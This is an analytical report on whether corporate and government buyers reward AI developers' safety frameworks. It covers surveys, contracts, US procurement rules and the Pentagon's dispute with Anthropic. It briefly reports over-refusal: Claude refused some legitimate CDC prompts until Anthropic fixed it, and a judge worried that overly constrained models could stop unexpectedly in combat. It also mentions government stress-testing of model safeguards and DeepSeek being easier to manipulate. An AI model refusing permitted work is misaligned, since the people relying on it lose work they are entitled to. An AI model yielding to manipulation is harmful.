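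Trials often miss even the faults that customers care about. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 140 people by the technology site VentureBeat. Among those whose organisations tested AI before using it, 61% had seen a system pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that expected to keep human approval for changes rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Each month's respondents were a different, self-selected group, so part of that rise may be chance. When VentureBeat asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 30% chose human review and 11% chose safety and policy evaluation.

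These buyers are adding their own protections, which work whatever the developer does. They may have a commercial reason to do so. Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) found that, among 360 organisations surveyed in May and June 2025, those that regularly assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to get high value from generative AI, though successful companies may simply have more money for assessments. Either way, a company that has a person check every important action has less need to know how carefully the developer tested the model, at least for the harms that the check can catch.

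The best evidence that a supplier's safety affects sales comes from an unnamed employee of a Chinese AI developer quoted by 张. The employee said that customers used to compare answers during a trial, but now also test whether the model carries out real tasks stably and under control. Customers often delay signing, ask for a new evaluation or go to a competitor because of *anquan*, the employee said, a word that covers both safety and security. The article describes limits on what the model can reach, records of what it does, and a stop mechanism that the model can't switch off. A supplier without these controls would lose business, so it has a real incentive to provide them, though the incentive is to protect the customer's own systems.

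### Contract and renewal

The contract determines what the customer can demand later. In their standard business terms of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train models on customers' content without permission, and to defend customers against certain copyright claims. They limited most other liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous year. Both required customers to follow their usage policies, but neither gave customers any rights under its safety framework.

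The limit on liability can be small compared with the damage. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that the large companies surveyed for a16z spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models. A company that paid all of that to one supplier could usually recover no more than $7 million, however serious the failure.

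According to 张, Anthropic also keeps the right to suspend a customer's access if it reasonably suspects a security threat or a breach of its rules, or if the law requires it, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A developer needs some such power to enforce its safeguards, but it means that a strict safety policy exposes the customer to a risk of interruption with no right to compensation. A large customer could try to make the content of the framework matter to the contract by negotiating a clause that required notice of any change to the framework, or that let the customer leave without penalty if the developer broke a commitment.

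Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, argues that having alternatives to switch to protects buyers more than a contract does. In 2011 a major database supplier stopped developing software for a type of server on which many companies ran critical systems. Those companies had contracts but no alternative to switch to. The argument applies as much to a supplier that withdraws a dangerous model as to one that raises its prices.

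Renewal would be a natural time to reread the framework. In Madrona's survey, 77% of companies reviewed their AI suppliers at least every six months. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP in 2026, so a customer that reviewed every six months would have had two or three new versions to read each time.

The threat to leave is weaker than such frequent reviews suggest. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October 2026 survey said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said it took over a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. Many buyers can still move new work elsewhere because they already have other suppliers. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were using or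 testing models from at least three developers. A developer that broke its framework might therefore lose its customers' new projects well before their existing ones.

### How frameworks reach business customers

Developers can use a safety framework in their marketing without making it part of the sale. When Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, it also mentioned its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as part of its work on safety. Anthropic did not claim that the certifier had approved the RSP, but a hurried reader could conclude that it had. The certificate lends credibility to a policy that the certifier may not have assessed.

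Buyers who go through a cloud company are one step further from the developer. Marshall (2026) points out in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that large companies often get their models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company's certificates cover the service it runs, and its contract covers access to that service. All three also have their own safety frameworks, but a company that gets Claude through Amazon could read Amazon's framework and learn little about how Anthropic decides to release a model.

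This may matter less as customers buy directly from developers. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. They interpret this as growing trust in the leading developers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has played down developers' promises more than most sellers have. According to 张, he advises companies not to rely only on a developer's assurances, but to assume from the start that a model has been compromised, isolate it and keep the means to stop it. The advice is sensible, and it also serves the interests of Microsoft, which sells security software and cloud services.

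### What surveys show about buyers' priorities

The result most favourable to safety as a selling point is two years old. Menlo Ventures, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2024), reported why organisations had switched language models. "Security and safety considerations" came first with 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The lead is only two points, and the first category combines a company's fear of losing its data with any concern about the wider world. Menlo also had a financial interest in the outcome, as an investor in Anthropic, which doubled its market share in the same report. Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024) mentions the investment and gives details of the sample.

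Menlo's later research emphasises performance. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that 66% of companies building AI applications had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had not changed models and 11% had changed suppliers. Companies moved to the best model even when older ones had become ten times cheaper. *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) uses the phrase "money follows capability" to sum up this year's spending.

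Price and security carry more weight in surveys from other sponsors. According to SaaStr, security and cost had gained on accuracy as criteria in a16z's 2025 survey. In a poll of chief information officers for Dataiku, a software company, 55% had changed model supplier at least once, mainly to cut costs. Menlo's much lower figure of 11% covers a single year, whereas Dataiku asked about any time in the past. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), the share of respondents who named the price of processing text as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% to 23% in a month.

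Ford (2024), of the research firm NewtonX, reports a survey that asked executives to "rank these eight key decision-making criteria" from 1 (least important) to 10 (most important). Reliability ranked first, with 52.1% calling it most important, ahead of functionality (39.2%) and value (36.7%). These shares add up to more than 100%, so many respondents must have given more than one criterion the top mark. The supplier's reputation ranked near the bottom, which casts doubt on the idea that a good name for safety wins customers, unless buyers count safety as part of reliability.

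| Survey | Respondents and date | Sponsor's interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menlo Ventures' 2024 report, quoted by Willison | 600 IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees; published November 2024 | Investor in Anthropic |
| Ford | 240 executives; published June 2024 | Sells market research |
| Menlo Ventures | 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups; June and July 2025 | Investor in Anthropic |
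| a16z | 100 chief information officers in 15 industries; 2025 | Investor in OpenAI |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million; published January 2026 | Investor in OpenAI |
| Dataiku | 600 chief information officers; published with advice for 2026 | Sells software for companies that use several models |
| Madrona | 150 senior decision-makers; 2026 | Invests in companies that sell to these buyers |

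The investors' surveys also disagree about which company leads. Tully and colleagues, whose firm had backed Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic took 40% of corporate spending on language models in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. Wang and colleagues at a16z, which invests in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The two surveys covered different groups, however, since a16z left out the coding start-ups that spend heavily on Anthropic's models. In Wing VC's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 61% of the largest companies ranked OpenAI first by number of uses and 11% ranked Anthropic first, which is closer to a16z's result.

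Catastrophic risk does not appear as a separate reason in any of these results. A buyer who cared about this risk could only have chosen a broader answer such as "security and safety" or "reputation". A better survey would ask respondents which of two models they would buy if price, performance and security were the same but one developer had weakened its framework.

### Whether regulated companies buy on safety

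Banks, insurers and hospitals have reason to favour a careful AI developer, since a failure could bring them fines as well as bad publicity, and some praise their supplier's caution. When the insurer Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic in January 2026, its chief executive, Oliver Bäte, said that Anthropic's focus on safety and transparency complemented Allianz's own commitment to its customers' trust. His statement is good evidence that Allianz wanted to be associated with a careful supplier, but weaker evidence of why it chose Anthropic, because companies tend to flatter each other in such announcements. The benefit to Allianz's image also depends more on Anthropic's reputation than on the text of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

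Market share figures give the claim little support. In Wang and colleagues' survey, where financial services and healthcare companies made up a quarter of the sample, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's, although Anthropic was growing faster. The results are not broken down by industry, and OpenAI had the advantage of starting early, so the overall figures could mask a preference for safety among banks. In the same survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. That trust need not depend on safety policies, since a bank may trust Microsoft because it has bought its software for twenty years.

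Regulations require these buyers to check many other things. An American hospital must have a contract that requires any supplier handling patient records to protect them. Since January 2025, banks and insurers in the European Union have had to secure the right to inspect and audit the suppliers of their most important technology services, and to plan how they would operate without those suppliers. A compliance officer with limited time will therefore ask for an audit report and an exit plan before asking about the risk of biological weapons.

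The audit rights could still be useful. European banks already have the legal right to demand evidence from an important technology supplier, and their supervisors can tell them what to look for. If a supervisor decided that a developer's failure to follow its framework threatened the stability of a bank's services, the bank would have a reason to use its contractual right to check.

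## How civilian governments vet AI suppliers

Public agencies buy AI under published rules, so outsiders can find out what an agency must ask a supplier much more easily than what a bank must ask.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, list procurement among four ways in which markets could reward careful AI developers, alongside insurance, auditing and due diligence. They do not claim that market forces alone would protect society. To value an investment in AI, they subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the expected return:

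$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda\sigma(X)$$

*E(X)* is the average return the buyer expects, *σ(X)* measures how far the return could differ from that average, and *λ* is larger for buyers who dislike uncertainty more. If an agency expects a chatbot to bring benefits worth 100, with a *σ* of 30, and its *λ* is 0.5, the chatbot is worth 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 85 to the agency. The formula counts harm to other people only if the buyer includes it in *E(X)*, which a company has little reason to do. An agency has more reason to include it because it answers to the public. If the agency put the expected harm to the public at 20, it would value the same chatbot at 65 and might choose a competitor's. In practice, officials mainly check for the harms their purchasing rules require them to consider.

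### The White House memoranda

American federal agencies are increasingly using large language models, according to the Government Accountability Office, as cited by Lawfare. The agencies take their purchasing instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget. In 2025, its director, Russell Vought, issued two memoranda on buying AI.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22, sets general rules for AI purchases. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025 and to older contracts they renew. It has no expiry date.

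Under M-25-22, an agency first brings together staff from departments such as purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy and law. They decide whether the planned use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output would be the main basis for a decision that seriously affects, for example, someone's rights, benefits or safety. If so, the agency tells bidders which documents it will need. It then tests the proposed systems as far as is practical. The contract must protect privacy, make it affordable to change supplier, and forbid the supplier from training its public or commercial models on the agency's non-public data without consent.

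The contract must also let the agency keep testing the system after the purchase. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it has to use data that resembles the data in real use and that the supplier cannot see, which keeps the supplier from tuning its product to the test. These tests are better evidence than most corporate trials provide, but they cover only whether the system suits the agency's work. The definition of high-impact AI mentions human life, critical infrastructure and public safety, but it concerns what the agency does with the output, not what a stranger could do with the same model. M-25-22 does not require an agency to ask for a developer's safety framework.

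Vought's other memorandum, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order against what President Trump called "woke AI". The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include terms on both principles in every new request for bids on a language model. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on to its purchasing staff in a May 2026 letter that also described M-25-22 as part of the current rules. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

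An agency buying a language model must request four things from the supplier:

- the usage policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

The list includes the usage policy but not a safety framework. A developer could attach its framework anyway, but the purchasing officer would have no instructions to read it.

Some information about catastrophic risk may still reach the agency, because leading developers report tests for dangerous abilities in their system cards. In a footnote, Vought allows agencies to use these disclosures more broadly when they compare bids, as long as the request for bids includes relevant criteria. An agency could therefore say in its request that it will give credit for strong safeguards against biological misuse, and then use the system card to award that credit, though the rules don't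 encourage this.

An agency that wants more detail can ask which kinds of output the supplier's filters block and what the supplier changed to comply with another country's regulations. A developer might mention its weapons classifiers in answer to the first question and European safety rules in answer to the second. But Vought tells agencies to keep such requests directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. An official who follows that advice will see a weapons classifier as a possible source of bias, so the developer may have to defend the safeguard and is unlikely to benefit from mentioning it.

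Under M-26-04, agencies should make the neutrality terms material to a supplier's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier's promise of neutrality can therefore meet the test for assurance, because the supplier could lose the sale by breaking it. The government could attach the same consequence to a commitment in a safety framework, but M-26-04 does not.

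Agencies do not have to follow either memorandum when buying for national security systems, although Vought encourages them to apply M-26-04 where practicable. The officials whose work most concerns weapons and cyberattacks therefore often buy under other policies.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI capabilities in general and defined "American AI Systems". In June, GSA proposed a revised version about protecting data in large language models. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other suppliers objected to the revision.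 Their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the wording on unbiased AI.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that cites the trade publication Nextgov. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

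The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is an important feature, and government data passes through it. Most of the terms protect that data, including records created by an agency's use of the model that could reveal how the agency works. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a supplier must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting supplier policies or terms of service. For example, a developer that stores conversations to detect misuse might have to change that practice for government customers.

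The terms closest to a safety framework concern changes to the model. A supplier has seven calendar days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The same deadline applies if bias increases or if performance or truthfulness gets worse. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems.

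A corporate customer would have to negotiate for this kind of notice. But the clause covers changes to the product, not to the developer's policies. Anthropic would probably have to report weakening the weapons classifier on a model it sold to an agency, but it would not have to report rewriting the RSP if the model stayed the same. The supplier also judges first whether a change is material, so it could avoid reporting a change by calling it minor until a government test showed otherwise.

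Some observers also worry that officials could misuse the broad power to test and suspend models. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and fears that officials could use the term to reject suppliers for political reasons. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, considers the final version much better than the drafts, but thinks an official could still use it to coerce a supplier. An agency that can suspend a model for any reason could drop a supplier because its safeguards are too weak or too restrictive.

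| Subject | M-25-22 | M-26-04 | GSA's clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and government data | Contract must cover both | Not a main concern | Main subject |
| Bias and truthfulness | Risks to civil rights | Main subject | Supplier must make reasonable efforts; government may test |
| Performance | Agency tests with its own data | Agency may ask for benchmark scores | Supplier must report a material decline |
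| Usage policy | No request | Agency must request it | Clause prevails over it in a conflict |
| Safety framework | No request | No request | No request in Will's or Wiley's account |

In its public statements about these purchases, the government discusses price more than catastrophic risk. In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement to supply Anthropic's models to federal agencies. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies get 40% off when they pay by the amount of text processed, with no minimum purchase. A discount that large would attract buyers who had never heard of the RSP, though the agencies may also value Anthropic's caution. The agreement also shows that civilian sales could grow in the same year as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses.

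### California, Britain and the European Union

Elsewhere, too, public buyers ask mostly about the system they are buying. California's 2024 guidelines tell state agencies to find out whether a bid includes generative AI and to assess the risks of the proposed use. British guidance suggests questions about bidders' use of AI and advises buyers to consider data quality, bias and dependence on one supplier. The European Union's voluntary model contract clauses, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025, follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A buyer could use these clauses to learn a great deal about software that screens benefit claims without learning how the developer of the underlying model handles the risk of biological weapons.

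California and the EU each legally require the largest developers to set out how they manage catastrophic risk. A purchasing officer there can assume that a leading developer has a framework, and would learn something new only by asking about its content or compliance.

### What suppliers wrote on a public form

In 2023 a group of American cities, counties and states formed the GovAI Coalition, which is unrelated to the research organisation GovAI. Over 600 public bodies now belong to it. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers on subjects such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Hundreds of suppliers have used the FactSheet, and they generally have to complete one before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

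*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the form helps officials judge what they buy. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total. They also collected 39 completed forms. Two of them scored the answers from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion.

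Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Ten forms received the middle score, usually because they named a type of data, such as old permit applications, but did not say which cities it came from.

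The forms were no better at reporting performance. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance without giving a number. Other suppliers gave a figure that officials couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, which could come from ten easy questions or ten thousand hard ones. None of the suppliers reported results on a public dataset, so officials had no common basis for comparing products.

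Suppliers had good commercial reasons to answer this way. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another answered a question about performance by promising to cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. Some officials wanted this kind of answer. One told the researchers that a product's technical workings did not matter as long as it solved the problem.

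Suppliers also took a risk by answering honestly and in detail, because public records laws may let competitors read whatever a supplier sends to a government, and suppliers regarded their methods as the source of their advantage. Many could not have answered every question, because they had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data that company had used. Some interviewees suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form, since "everyone is using GPT".

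Officials had little information, so they often relied on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as signs of a well-run supplier. Many also lacked the expertise to interpret a more technical answer. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certificate covers a model's behaviour, biases or suitability for a particular job. Officials who rely on the existing certificates learn as little about the model as corporate buyers do.

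Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless think the form is worth keeping, because a poor answer can start a useful conversation. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could then ask who does the reviews, how many outputs they check and what happens when they find a problem. One official said a supplier had answered as well as it could, though imperfectly, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. One supplier thought sharing more with state and local governments brought more opportunities.

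This defence of the form is reasonable, but it depends on officials having the time and knowledge to follow up. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining the form with independent audits, pilot projects and direct testing, and advise the coalition not to certify suppliers on their answers alone. They also suggest that governments tell one another how earlier purchases turned out, which would mean that a supplier that misled one city risked losing sales to others.

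The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them unusually good access but also some reason to look for value in the form. They did not measure whether better answers won more contracts. They studied suppliers of applications for local government, such as tools for processing permits or finding run-down buildings, and most of the suppliers they interviewed had 50 employees or fewer. Their findings therefore apply to leading AI developers only by analogy. Unlike a supplier that leaves the form's performance question blank, OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards full of test results. But their incentives are similar, because they also know that customers, competitors and lawyers will read whatever they publish. They too can choose which tests to describe in detail.

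### Government tests of frontier models

Governments can test AI models themselves rather than rely on what developers write about them. Since August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, that let its staff test their models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading developers' models. Both bodies examine abilities that safety frameworks also cover, such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. They could tell a purchasing officer whether a model's safeguards withstood a determined attack, which few agencies could find out for themselves.

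Federal purchasing rules make little use of government safety testing. Both memoranda exclude the development of tests and standards for general use, such as methods for red-teaming AI, from their scope. Neither directs officials to request the government's test results or wait for them before signing a contract. Officials can still read published results. In September 2025, the American centre compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found DeepSeek's easier to manipulate. But M-25-22 already directs agencies to buy American AI where the law allows, so the finding has probably seldom changed a purchase. A comparison of OpenAI's safeguards with Anthropic's would be more useful to an agency choosing between them, but the public often gets only a short summary of the tests on those companies' models, in the developer's own system card.

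Linking the tests to purchasing could also make them less informative. Developers give testers access voluntarily, and testers learn more when a developer provides early versions and help from its engineers. A developer that expected to lose a federal contract over a bad result might offer less access. The government could avoid this by making the tests a condition of sale, although a developer might then give up the contract if the tests were too intrusive.

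Agencies already have most of the powers they would need to test a supplier's AI for safety. M-25-22 requires suppliers to allow the access and time for an independent evaluation, and GSA's clause lets the government test for safety. A purchasing office could ask the Commerce Department's specialists to run such a test before a large order. The cost would be hard to justify for one agency's chatbot, but much easier to justify if every agency could use the results. M-25-22 also bars contract terms that would stop agencies from sharing a supplier's test results within the government.

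## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to cut Anthropic off from military work and military contractors. It acted after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the department could use its model, Claude. Both restrictions came from Anthropic's usage policy, and the RSP was not in dispute.

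### The contract and its two limits

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

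By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work already had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

Anthropic could not enforce either prohibition. Once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It had to trust the department to comply, whereas usually it is the buyer who has to take a developer's safety promises on trust.

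### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

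Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. Lin describes their emails as respectful. In public, Amodei wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage or disrupt government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin points out that the first threat treated the company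 as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to agreeing a contract, but they never signed one.

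### What a designation does to a supplier and its customers

Hegseth used two laws. Under the older one, the department can keep a company's products out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. It can also exclude products that contractors use for such systems, if the contract requires them or the contractor relies on them heavily. The law does not cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally. A contractor would have to remove Claude from targeting software it builds for the army, but could still use it to write job advertisements.

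Hegseth's order to contractors, by contrast, covered all business with Anthropic, military or not, and Lin found that he had no legal authority to give it. In early March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the prohibition to contracts across the defence industry.

Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some needed to re-engineer products to keep their military work. The members also had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. For many contractors that would be cheaper than proving that Claude was never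 used on a forbidden system, so a supplier can lose far more business from a designation than the law requires.

The department itself took longer than 180 days to stop using Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reported on 20 October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, that the department had stopped using Claude.

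### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won one case and lost the other, and some reports mention only one of them.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
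| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court's view of why the department acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Still pending | Government's appeal against an earlier injunction (as of October) | Anthropic's request for a rehearing (as of 20 November) |

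In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that the company met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he spoke only of the risk in future versions of the model. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other developer's "black box" model.

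According to Clearinghouse's summary of the San Francisco case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin set aside the designation under the older law, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. She did not require the department to buy Claude.

The Washington court refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April, after weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion upholding the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that he read the 2018 law as covering manipulation whether its motives are good or bad. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", but Katsas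 answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use old versions for ever.

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings are largely consistent on what the two laws mean. The judges disagreed mainly about the department's motive. Lin noted that the department had accepted the two restrictions for two years and recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The April order had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's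 *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November Anthropic could therefore sell to civilian agencies and do unrelated business with military contractors, but it was still excluded from the department's own supply chain.

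### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. According to extracts OpenAI published, the department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Days later, after criticism, OpenAI added that the department shall not intentionally use its system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws.

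OpenAI presented these terms as protecting much the same limits as Anthropic's. The weapons clause is considerably weaker, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, whereas Anthropic's restriction applied whether or not such a rule existed. OpenAI said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. Even so, the clause mostly gives OpenAI a contractual claim if the department breaks rules it already has to follow. The surveillance clause is closer to Anthropic's, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about Americans whose data the system collects while monitoring someone else.

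OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards running. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. But OpenAI's arrangement differs in kind from Anthropic's, since it relies partly on technology that OpenAI operates and less on a contractual prohibition.

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so a new supplier could expect the department to demand that it also allow any lawful use of its models.

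### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

The department's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress decides which weapons and surveillance are lawful, and courts can hear complaints. If an unelected supplier such as Anthropic adds its own prohibitions to the law, it takes over part of a public decision, however good its reasons.

Such prohibitions also have to be interpreted, sometimes quickly. If an analyst wants to search a large set of phone records for a foreign agent, and some of the records belong to Americans, someone has to decide whether the search is mass surveillance. The department did not want a software company to make that decision. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them for an exception in real time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role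 in operations beyond the usage policy, but even a right to grant exceptions would matter to an officer who needed one urgently.

A model can also refuse a legitimate request when its developer didn't intend it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths before anyone fixed it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down unexpectedly "deeply sobering". The Pentagon will also need new versions for years, and cannot easily inspect what a developer has trained into them.

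Anthropic's case starts from what it knows about its product. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. A manufacturer has good reason to refuse to sell its product for a use it knows the product is unfit for, even if the buyer could legally take the risk.

Amodei argued that lawmakers had written the existing surveillance rules before AI changed what surveillance could do. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read. A model could read them all and lawfully assemble a profile of each person. In practice, the law relied on agencies having too few staff to do this, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would give Americans little protection.

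Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's position was that it could refuse some uses of Claude while leaving the department free to fight as it chose.

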